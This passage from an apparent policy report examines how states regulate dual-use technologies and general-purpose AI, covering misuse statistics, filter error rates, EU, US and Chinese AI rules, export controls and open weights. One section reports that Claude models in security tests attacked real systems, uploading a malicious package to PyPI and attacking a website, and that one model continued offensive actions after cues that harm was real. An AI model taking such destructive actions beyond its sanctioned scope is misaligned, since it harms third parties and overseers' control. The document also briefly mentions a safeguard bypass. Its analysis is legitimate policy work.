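Across all eight technologies, worst-case harm best predicts how strict today's domestic rules are. Nuclear power faces the strictest rules, followed by chemical precursors and synthetic DNA. An ordinary buyer of encryption, satellite images, an approved drone, a GPS receiver or a computer usually faces no check. The clearest exceptions are the American ban on new foreign drones, which stems in large part from industrial policy and fear of dependence on China, and Britain's order to Apple. The ranking also depends on grading encryption's worst-case harm as medium. If that harm is graded high, encryption is another exception.

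Harm is much worse at explaining when rules change. Scientists had made poliovirus from synthetic material by 2002, but the United States first tried to make screening a condition of funding more than twenty years later. Encryption could hide a terrorist's messages as well in 2000 as in 1996. A computer of 100,000 MTOPS was just as useful for weapons research after the limit rose above it in 2002.

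The availability of substitutes is a better guide to when states loosen their rules, provided that domestic substitutes and workarounds count as well as foreign products. It fits the relaxation of controls on encryption, satellite images, attack drones, GPS and the later computers. Chokepoints and distinguishability explain less. A strict rule doesn't need a chokepoint, since the American cap on cold medicine applies in thousands of shops. Most of the five technologies have the same low grade for distinguishability, despite very different rules.

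However, governments don't always loosen rules when substitutes exist. The American limit on images of Israel lasted about eight years after sharper foreign images became available, and the rules on synthetic DNA are tightening even though it has many foreign suppliers. Governments may accept a rule that can be evaded when the possible harm is great enough. If so, substitutes would lead to looser rules mainly where officials consider the worst outcome tolerable.

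## How much use of general-purpose AI is misuse

The prediction that states will regulate general-purpose AI leniently because most of its use is harmless depends on how much of its use is harmful. AI developers publish detailed statistics on ordinary use, but their figures on misuse are patchy and hard to compare.

### What people do with chatbots

In 2025 Aaron Chatterji and colleagues published what was then the largest study of how people use ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. According to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, they drew 1.58 million messages at random and had software sort them so that no researcher needed to read them. About 70% of use was unrelated to work, according to OpenAI's summary of the results, *How people are using ChatGPT*. People asked for information or advice in 49% of messages, wanted the chatbot to produce something in 40%, and expressed themselves in the other 11%.

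OpenAI now updates these figures regularly. Its *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages up to September 2026, but only from plans that individuals manage. The data leave out corporate accounts and Codex, the company's coding tool, so OpenAI thinks they probably understate business and technical use.

Anthropic sorts conversations with its chatbot, Claude, into work, coursework and personal use. The March edition of its Economic Index (Anthropic, 2026) reported that personal use had risen from 35% to 42% of conversations between November and February. The June edition (Anthropic, 2026) put personal use at about 35% on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. Claude most often produced explanations, documents and advice, and requests for recipes peaked at around 6 p.m.

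The measured share of each type of use depends heavily on whose conversations researchers sample. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, put personal use at between 55% and 64%. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) drew on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, and classified 41% of non-work conversations as self-expression, against 11% in OpenAI's worldwide data. Misuse rates may also vary between samples, so one sample's rate shouldn't be assumed to hold for everyone.

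These studies don't measure misuse. The researchers sorted conversations by topic and purpose, so a fraudulent email would count as writing and a question about poisons as seeking information. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) also excluded banned users, the people most likely to have misused ChatGPT, when it measured how people's use grows after they sign up.

The studies don't separate civilian from military use either. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that more than a billion people use ChatGPT. That is far more than serve in all the world's armed forces, so the civilian share of users must be very high. The civilian share of revenue is harder to guess. An army that bought access through an institutional contract wouldn't appear in the individual data.

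### Bans, revenue and threat reports

The largest published number on misuse is Anthropic's count of banned accounts. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) gives 690,000 for the first half of 2025. Later editions report 1.45 million for the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, January 2026) and 11.4 million for the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, July 2026), more than sixteen times the figure of a year earlier.

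Misuse may have grown much less than the number of bans. In 2025 Anthropic named only breaches of its usage policy as grounds for a ban, but in 2026 it also listed breaches of its terms of service and its rules on where people may use Claude. Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026) says the company can also ban users under 18. Anthropic doesn't break the total down by reason, so a ban for being under 18 counts the same as a ban for writing malware. It also doesn't give the total number of accounts alongside the bans, and one person can open several accounts, so outsiders can't calculate what share of users were banned.

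Anthropic's child-safety figures are more informative, because hardly anyone disputes that this is misuse. The company sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American clearing house, in the first half of 2026. In 12,614 of them, software had matched a file to known abuse material. Another 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for uncatalogued material. The count still partly reflects the detection tools, since a known image is much easier to find than a new one.

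Customers who broke Anthropic's rules brought in an estimated 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to the company's filing for a stock-market listing, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). That share isn't negligible, but it measures revenue rather than users, and breaking a company's rules isn't the same as harming the public. For example, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers illicit distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers without permission. Distillation takes many requests, so a few such customers could account for a lot of revenue, and the most direct victim is Anthropic itself.

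The other, more alarming offences in that report include cyberattacks, surveillance, fraud, and work on biological and conventional weapons, all of which Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic warns that the cases "aren't typical misuse", because it picked the most notable and novel ones. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks that the company had disrupted and reported since February 2024. A year later, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* described two influence operations, one Russian and one Iranian. Such reports are good evidence of what misusers attempt but poor evidence of how common misuse is, since a company that hired more investigators would probably find more cases.

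### What developers can't see

A developer sees only the part of an operation that passes through its own product. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that people who misuse AI usually combine it with websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use different AI models at different stages. Someone who asks one chatbot for a list of journalists and another for a polite email may look harmless to both companies.

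It can also be hard to tell how much AI contributed to an operation. The Russian operation ran a fake research centre in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that much of what the centre published seemed to be original research by local employees, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. A count of misused accounts would include this operation whether ChatGPT did most of its work or very little.

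Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model. Once the model is on a user's own computer, its developer can't see what it is used for, count the requests or ban the account. This gives careful criminals a reason to prefer open-weight models, so misuse of them could well be more common than misuse of ChatGPT or Claude. But people who want privacy for lawful reasons prefer them too, and there is no good way to find out which group is larger.

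People also disagree about what misuse is. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* describes banned accounts, probably Chinese, that generated social media comments blaming AI data centres for higher electricity bills. An American who sincerely held that opinion could ask ChatGPT to write the same comment. OpenAI objected to the covert foreign campaign, which nobody could recognise from one comment. OpenAI was probably right to object, but it also needs data centres, so a critic of them might prefer that somebody else decide who counts as a misuser.

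The share of general-purpose AI use that is misuse is uncertain partly because misuse has no settled definition. It may be several per cent of revenue if every breach of a developer's rules counts, but it is probably tiny if only attempts at serious crime count. The size of that smaller share can't be determined from bans or threat reports.

### One in a million

Suppose one user in a million wants to do serious harm. Among a billion users, that is 1,000 people, even though 99.9999% of users are lawful. Most of the 1,000 would presumably fail, but one success could be catastrophic if the goal were a pandemic.

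By mid-2025, people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. If one in a million were harmful, that would be more than 2,500 harmful messages a day.

One remedy is to screen requests and stop only the harmful ones. Suppose 100 of 10 million requests are harmful, and a filter catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

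| | Harmful | Lawful | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | about 10,000 | about 10,095 |
| Let through | 5 | about 9,989,900 | about 9,989,905 |
| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |

The filter handles 99.9% of requests correctly, but under 1% of the requests it flags are harmful (95 out of about 10,095). Making it more sensitive would hardly help, because even if it caught all 100 harmful requests, about 99% of those it flagged would still be lawful. Its designers would have to cut false alarms about a hundredfold, to roughly one in 100,000 lawful requests, for half of the flagged requests to be harmful.

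A second check can clear many of the lawful requests that the filter flags, as expert review does for DNA orders. Suppose reviewers stop 95% of the harmful requests that reach them and 1% of the lawful ones. They would stop about 90 harmful requests and 100 lawful ones, so nearly half of their refusals would be correct. But at 2.5 billion messages a day, the filter would flag about 2.5 million, and checking them would take about 5,000 reviewers reading 500 each. Using software for the second check would be cheaper, but it might make the same mistakes as the filter.

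These error rates are invented. Appeals against Anthropic's bans provide some of the closest real evidence, though it is limited. In the first half of 2026, the company received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, which is about 11% of appeals but 0.4% of the bans in the same period. Neither figure is the filter's error rate, because most banned users never appealed. Some of them may have been innocent people who gave up, and others criminals who opened another account.

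### Burdening everyone to stop a few

How much a false flag matters depends on what happens next. If a chatbot declines one question, a lawful user loses a little time. If a rule required the company to close the account or call the police, it would have to do so over about 10,000 lawful requests for every 95 harmful ones. Toxicologists and security researchers would be flagged repeatedly because their jobs involve asking suspicious-looking questions, while people looking for recipes would rarely be flagged.

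A rule could require an identity check for every user instead of relying on a filter. If one user in a million were a misuser and the check took a minute, it would take up nearly two years of lawful users' combined time per misuser. As in the earlier cost model, this could be worthwhile if it reliably prevented a pandemic, but absurd if it prevented one fraudulent email. The check would also have to work against people who can borrow an identity or download an open-weight model. Anthropic has so far taken a narrower approach. In April 2026, Business Today reported that the company had begun asking only some Claude users to verify their identity.

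A low rate of misuse is a good argument against heavy penalties for a single flag and against burdensome checks on everyone to prevent minor harms, but a much weaker argument against a minimally burdensome check on the few requests that could contribute to a disaster.

### Harm without a misuser

Counting misusers also leaves out damage that a model does when nobody intended it. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had attacked real computer systems during security tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library from which programmers download software. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company's website in four runs. Anthropic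 searched 481 million transcripts and found four such incidents, all in tests that the same outside partner had built.

The people who set up the tests deserve much of the blame. The models also ran without the cyber safeguards in Anthropic's released products. But the configuration mistake doesn't explain everything. Anthropic found that when researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, even though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. Anthropic also says the models never hid their actions and sometimes tried to stop. It thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

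The testers in these tests were using Claude for a lawful and beneficial purpose, so any survey of AI use would count their sessions as legitimate. The website would still have been attacked even if all AI use were civilian. Properly isolating the test from the internet would have prevented the attack, but identity checks and filters for malicious users would not have.

Unintended harm can increase with lawful use, as it did when well-meaning beginners took up flying drones. If a model did something destructive once in every 100 million tasks, and people gave it a billion harmless tasks a day, they should expect about ten destructive actions a day without any misuse.

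## What rules on general-purpose AI respond to

The main AI rules depend on what people use a model for, how capable it is, who the customer is, or where the customer's company has its headquarters. Many combine several of these tests. None is based on how much AI use is misuse, and a legislature could hardly write such a rule, because nobody has a reliable figure for it.

### Europe regulates both uses and models

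The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sorts uses of AI by risk. A company that uses AI to filter spam has almost no duties under the Act. If it uses AI to screen job applicants, the Act treats that use as high-risk, and the maker of the software will have to manage the risks, document the software and allow for human oversight. Both uses are civilian and lawful, but the Act treats the spam filter leniently because its mistakes do little damage.

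The Act excludes purely military AI and, according to the European Commission, research before a product's release. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, retains the exclusion for systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The Act therefore puts stricter duties on recruitment software than on an army's targeting software. The main reason is that member states keep control of national security, but anyone who predicted the Act's strictness from civilian share would expect the opposite.

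The rules for general-purpose models depend mostly on capability. Regulators estimate it from the number of floating-point operations, or individual calculations, that a developer's computers performed during training. There are two thresholds:

- Above 10²³ operations, a model that can generate language counts as general-purpose, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Its provider must document the model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.
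- Above 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". The provider must also notify the Commission, test the model by trying to make it misbehave, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from hackers.

The extra duties come from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. They don't include getting permission before release, so both tiers score 2 on the leniency scale.

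A large number of lawful users can add to a provider's duties. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the official text as amended to July 2026, the Commission can also classify a model below 10²⁵ operations as a systemic risk. One criterion, listed in an annex, is the model's reach, which the Commission presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access, even if they all use the model for harmless work. The claim about civilian use predicts the opposite, but the criterion makes sense if regulators worry about accidents, since a fault in a popular model affects more people.

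Training compute is a rough measure of capability. Developers know it before release, when a model has no users and its misuse rate can't be known. But better algorithms let developers get the same capability from less compute, and the industry as a whole keeps using more. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass the 10²⁵ threshold within months. The Commission can change the threshold and says it is under review. American officials had the same trouble with their limits on computer exports in the 1990s.

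### What the 2026 amendment changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), it postponed the duties for listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment, from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to August 2028. Delays in writing technical standards helped cause the postponement, and that reason for giving companies more time applies whoever their customers are.

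One change does favour harmless uses. Unless its failure would endanger people, AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a "safety component", a category that brings stricter duties. A car's music recommendations, for example, shouldn't need the same checks as its emergency braking.

The amendment also banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. Orrick explains that it covers systems designed for these purposes and systems that could foreseeably produce such images because they lack reasonable safeguards. An image generator with millions of users could therefore fall under the ban even if nearly all of them use it for harmless purposes. Its maker can avoid the ban by adding safeguards.

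### State laws and federal resistance

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. These developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, follows California's law closely but sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

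These laws are explicitly about worst-case harm. The revenue test exempts small companies from the most expensive duties, but it also moves a developer with enough paying customers into the stricter category, even if those customers are harmless.

The federal government has opposed state regulation of AI without replacing it. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes its attempts to limit state laws. An executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband funding. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal law overrides state laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. None of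 these is a statute, and EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the commission can cancel a state law.

Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI. The new version relies on notices to the public, and EPIC complained that it dropped important safety and testing requirements. The state loosened its rules under pressure from xAI and the federal government, and there is no sign that residents' use of AI had become more lawful.

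Congress may limit which AI rules states can make. Kelley (2026) reported on a bipartisan House draft from June in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. The draft's successor, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from adding duties for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports, but would let them regulate the people and businesses that use AI. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, now also wants to preserve state laws that are more protective than the bill. Broadband Breakfast expects the debate to move to the new Democratic House in January 2027.

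### How two Claude models became controlled exports

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), public reports traced the order to a warning from an American company. Researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards, which exposed the models' ability to discover unknown software flaws and write working attacks. The order covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign from American users at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

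The order formally scores 3 because it required a licence, but its effect on most customers was a 4. Officials had learned something about what the models could do for an attacker, though the models' users were no less lawful than before.

Capability may not be the whole explanation. Anthropic said the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models had them too. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* reports speculation that the government was singling out Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply chain risk in February. But according to DW, officials were also cautious about OpenAI, which they asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

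On 26 June the department let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic described them as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Four days later the department lifted the order completely. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* attributes this to new safeguards. That reason fits an explanation based on the models' capability better than one based on who their customers were.

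The legal basis was new as well. Three official opinions between 2009 and 2014 had held that using software over the internet, without receiving a copy, was not an export. Mayer Brown notes that Congress was considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests the department may not have had that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

### A chip rule that exempts shopping recommendations

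An American chip rule that took effect on 19 November also covers access. A Chinese company that couldn't buy the best American-designed chips could still rent them in a foreign data centre. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use the chips to supply a significant amount of computing to a company headquartered in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The same applies if the company's parent is headquartered in one of those places.

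Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip released in 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. At 40% of their top 16-bit speed, that many chips would take about a year to perform 10²⁵ operations. The rule therefore covers customers much smaller than the largest AI developers.

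The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that picks products for shoppers or posts for social media users. This is the clearest case in American AI policy of a civilian use leading to leniency. If a Chinese online shop rents 1,000 H100s to recommend shoes, the data centre's supplier doesn't need a licence under this control, but it does if a Chinese hospital group rents the same chips to train a model that reads X-rays, even though both customers are civilian. The bureau says it exempted recommender systems because they "do not pose the same national security threat", and it doesn't extend that reasoning to every peaceful use.

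Banks got a similar exemption from encryption controls before the general public did. In both cases, officials exempted a valuable commercial use that they thought they could recognise. But a chip used for shopping recommendations can later be used to train a language model, so the chip exemption depends on data centres knowing what their customers are doing. The rule therefore requires a licence if a customer switches from an exempt use to a controlled one.

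Where a company is headquartered matters as much as how it uses the chips. The rule adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the seller files reports. A data centre in Malaysia with an American parent company could therefore be exempt, while another running the same software for the same customers would need a licence.

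The same rule formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and controlled the weights, or trained parameters, of some closed models. The government never enforced the Diffusion Rule, which industry and allied countries had protested. Without it, the United States has no published export category for model weights, but officials can still restrict a particular company's models by private letter, as they did in the June order.

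The Bureau of Industry and Security promised to promote American technology "for legitimate commercial purposes" when it announced its new rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Yet Morrison Foerster describes a long-term expansion of chip controls, "in fits and starts", since October 2022. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and AI has since become a mass-market product. Chip controls mostly tightened during this time, unlike encryption controls, which loosened as a mass civilian market developed. The weak form of the claim is defensible only if other changes, mainly in the models' capabilities and the rivalry with China, explain the tightening.

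### China's draft export list

In October 2026 China proposed to control exports of 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and solar power. 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article from the magazine 南风窗, reports that the draft would ban 14 of them from export and require licences for the other 26. Companies have to register exports of the listed technologies until the final rules take effect. A model's core technology would need a licence if the model met any one of these conditions:

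- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the ten most capable in the world.

The ranking test avoids the problem with Europe's compute threshold, because it always covers ten models however fast the field moves. But it could release a model from control just because ten others had overtaken it, even if the model were as dangerous as before. AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, have separate limits. One covers planning software that can reliably break a task into 20 or more steps.

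The draft also contains a test of dominant use. The draft would ban the export of high-performance agents "specially or mainly" for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work, while an equally capable agent with mainly commercial uses would apparently need only a licence. This test is close to the "predominant civil applications" test that the United States abandoned in 2013. It is good support for the weak form of the claim, although even the commercial agent would score 3.

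Ordinary customers abroad would notice little, because the draft doesn't cover access through apps, websites or programming interfaces. It mainly restricts transfers of ownership, licences to use intellectual property abroad, and the installation of unpublished models on foreign computers. 荣 connects this with Manus, an AI agent company that moved from China to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta. The Chinese government blocked the sale in April. If the aim is to keep companies and their know-how in China, the government has no reason to stop foreigners from paying to use a Chinese chatbot.

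The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. Three Chinese models exceed 2 trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0. The exemption would cover the open versions of Kimi and Qwen but not ERNIE, which is closed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, would be controlled because of its ranking if its developer hadn't published the weights. A new model's first release might still need permission because the model isn't public yet, though AsiaOne reported in October that open-source exports would get simplified licensing.

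Europe gives open models a much smaller concession than China does. The European Commission's *Article 53* relieves their providers of most documentation duties unless the model poses a systemic risk, a limit that China's exemption does not have.

### The rules compared

| Rule | What it depends on | Does ordinary civilian use help? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Training compute, other signs of capability, reach | No, and many users can add duties | 2 |
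| EU rules on uses | Risk of the use | Yes, if the use is low-risk | 0 to 4 |
| California and New York | Training compute, revenue | No | 2 |
| US order on two Claude models | Cyber capability, nationality of users | No | 3 on paper, 4 in effect |
| US chip rule on remote access | Computing power, headquarters | For recommender systems | 3, or 0 if exempt |
| China's draft list | Compute, size, rank, training data, main use | For online services and some agents | 3 or 4, or 0 if exempt |

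Most of the leniency goes to particular uses or ways of delivering a product. No rule in the table exempts a highly capable model because most of its users are harmless. The American order and the European duties apply to models that millions of people might use for recipes and homework.

### Is AI like cryptography?

Miles Brundage and colleagues suggested in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that controls on AI might come to resemble those on cryptography. They doubted that limiting the spread of AI code could fully prevent misuse, because not everyone would comply and determined governments could steal the code.

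The analogy with encryption works well for published weights. A file of weights is as easy to copy as an encryption program, and a government can't recall it once people have downloaded it. China's exemption for public technology reflects this. The rules are also similar in form. Training compute, like key length in the 1990s, gives officials a number to write into a regulation, though the technology keeps outgrowing it.

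The comparison with encryption works much less well for the rest of the AI industry. A capable programmer could write a strong encryption program alone and run it on a home computer, but training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can design or make. Running a very large model also takes a lot of hardware. At one byte per parameter, a model with 2 trillion parameters needs 2 terabytes of memory, as much as 25 H100 chips hold. Even compressed to half that size, it would be far too big for a laptop, although smaller and less capable models fit easily.

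Most people use a model by sending requests to a company's computers rather than downloading it. The company can refuse a request, close an account or withdraw the model, as Anthropic did in June. The makers of encryption software in the 1990s generally couldn't do any of this after a sale. Satellite imagery is a better precedent for hosted AI than encryption software, because in both cases the state can reach many users through a few operators.

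So Brundage and colleagues were partly right. Governments have treated published weights somewhat as they came to treat encryption software, but they have tightened controls on chips and, at least briefly, on hosted models. Someone forecasting from encryption alone would have missed most of what the United States did in 2026.

### Regulate the use or the model?

Some people want governments to regulate the uses of AI and leave models alone. The best argument is that the same model can write a poem or reject a job applicant, and only the second needs a regulator. Employment and medical regulators already understand the harms in their own fields. A rule about hiring also doesn't become obsolete when somebody trains a bigger model. The precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose ban on toxic chemicals depends on what they are intended for.

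The Chemical Weapons Convention bans a purpose, but it also needs schedules of chemicals and inspectors, because a ban on a purpose does little against people who hide their purpose. Employers can be expected to obey a law on AI in hiring, since they are easy to find and have reputations to protect, but someone who wants a model's help with a pathogen won't fill in a risk assessment. A use-based rule also comes too late if a single misuse would be catastrophic, and it does little about a model that causes damage while its user is doing something lawful.

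Others therefore favour rules for the most capable models. Very few companies can afford to train these models, so the rules affect few businesses, and developers can test for dangerous abilities before release. In the illustrative model, this targets the cases with the greatest harm per misuse while keeping the cost per lawful use low. The chemical schedules, which put the most dangerous substances under the strictest rules, are again a precedent, as are the old limits on fast computers.

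Neither precedent fits completely. Sarin has the same properties wherever somebody makes it, but a model can become more dangerous after release if a user gives it new tools, trains it further or finds a way around its safeguards. The June order followed the discovery of a way around a model's safeguards. The limits on computers failed because buyers could link cheap machines together. A compute threshold has a similar weakness if developers can get dangerous capabilities from smaller models. Regulators could test capabilities directly, but they would need reliable tests, and a developer might not know which rules applied until it had paid for training.

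### Checking customers

A third group would leave powerful models on the market and restrict who can use their riskiest functions. For example, a hospital's security team could get help finding flaws in its own network, but an anonymous new user could not. Most lawful users would be unaffected, and a company could adjust the restrictions within hours of learning about a new danger. Customer checks for DNA orders are the usual precedent.

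A DNA company, though, ships a physical product to an address and can compare the order with known pathogens. A request to an AI model is harder to classify, and the customer may be using a stolen account. The June order, which cut off Americans' access too, also showed that access controls protect lawful users only if the company has a working way to identify them before an emergency.

Customer checks also depend on keeping the weights secret. A thief who copies them can run the model without an account, so the EU's cybersecurity duty for systemic-risk models also helps prevent misuse. If an open model is nearly as good as the restricted one, a refused customer can download the open model instead.

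### Open weights

Defenders of open-weight models rely most heavily on the encryption precedent. They argue that restricting American or European publishers would do little good when anyone can download Chinese models, and would give Chinese developers more of the market. Outside researchers can examine an open model in ways that a company might not allow with a closed one. Users can also run it without sending their data to anyone.

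The events of June also strengthened their argument about dependence on a few companies. A business that relied on Fable 5 lost it overnight because of an order unrelated to its own conduct, whereas a downloaded model would have kept working. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded in 2024 that there wasn't enough evidence to justify restricting open weights, and recommended monitoring them. That was reasonable at the time, but it came before models could find unknown software flaws and write working attacks.

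Critics reply that publication can't be undone. In June the government and Anthropic were able to withdraw a model, add safeguards and restore it within three weeks. If Anthropic had published the weights, copies without the new safeguards would have stayed in circulation. Anyone with the right skills can also remove an open model's safeguards by training it a little more.

Encryption is an imperfect precedent here because it mainly protects the person who uses it. It can hide a criminal's plans, but a capable model might help with the attack itself. The model might help defenders just as much, for instance by finding flaws so that they can fix them first, so the comparison with encryption doesn't settle whether publication does more harm than good. The case for restricting an open model depends on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, including with other open models. For most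 models that addition is probably small, so a restriction would have little benefit. The case for delaying publication is strongest for a model clearly ahead of every open one, because attackers don't yet have a substitute and defenders could use the delay to prepare.

### Are model weights speech?

In the United States, a law against publishing weights would also have to survive a First Amendment challenge. The argument for protection starts from the Bernstein and Junger cases, in which appeals courts treated encryption source code as speech. Publishing weights shares scientific information with people who can study the model and build on it. A licence requirement for publication would be a prior restraint, which American courts rarely allow.

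The usual reply is that weights are a working device, because nobody can read trillions of parameters as an explanation of anything, the way a programmer can read source code to learn how it works. The judges in Bernstein were careful not to hold that all software is speech. The Junger court thought the government could regulate code for what it does, under a less demanding test than the one for censoring ideas. In 2001 another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, even though it accepted that the program was speech.

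That reply goes too far if it means that weights get no protection because they are only numbers. A digital song is also a string of numbers that nobody reads, and the First Amendment protects music. Researchers also learn things from weights. A better reply is that a model can carry out instructions, so a government might restrict it for the attacks it makes possible, not for any idea it conveys.

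Courts might therefore accept a narrow rule based on tested capabilities, with deadlines and a right of appeal. A vague licensing power would be easier to challenge, because unlimited official discretion was one of the main faults the Bernstein court found. The free-speech argument is weaker against controls on chips, which are hardware, and against controls on paid access to a hosted model, where the company isn't publishing its weights.

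Developers could also challenge transparency laws on free speech grounds, by arguing that a duty to publish a safety plan forces them to speak. In 2024 a federal appeals court sided with X, formerly Twitter, in a challenge to part of a California law that made social media companies report how they moderated controversial content. A report on cybersecurity tests is more factual than an opinion about hate speech, so California's AI law may be easier to defend. But a state that chose disclosure because it seemed the mildest form of regulation could still have to justify it in court.
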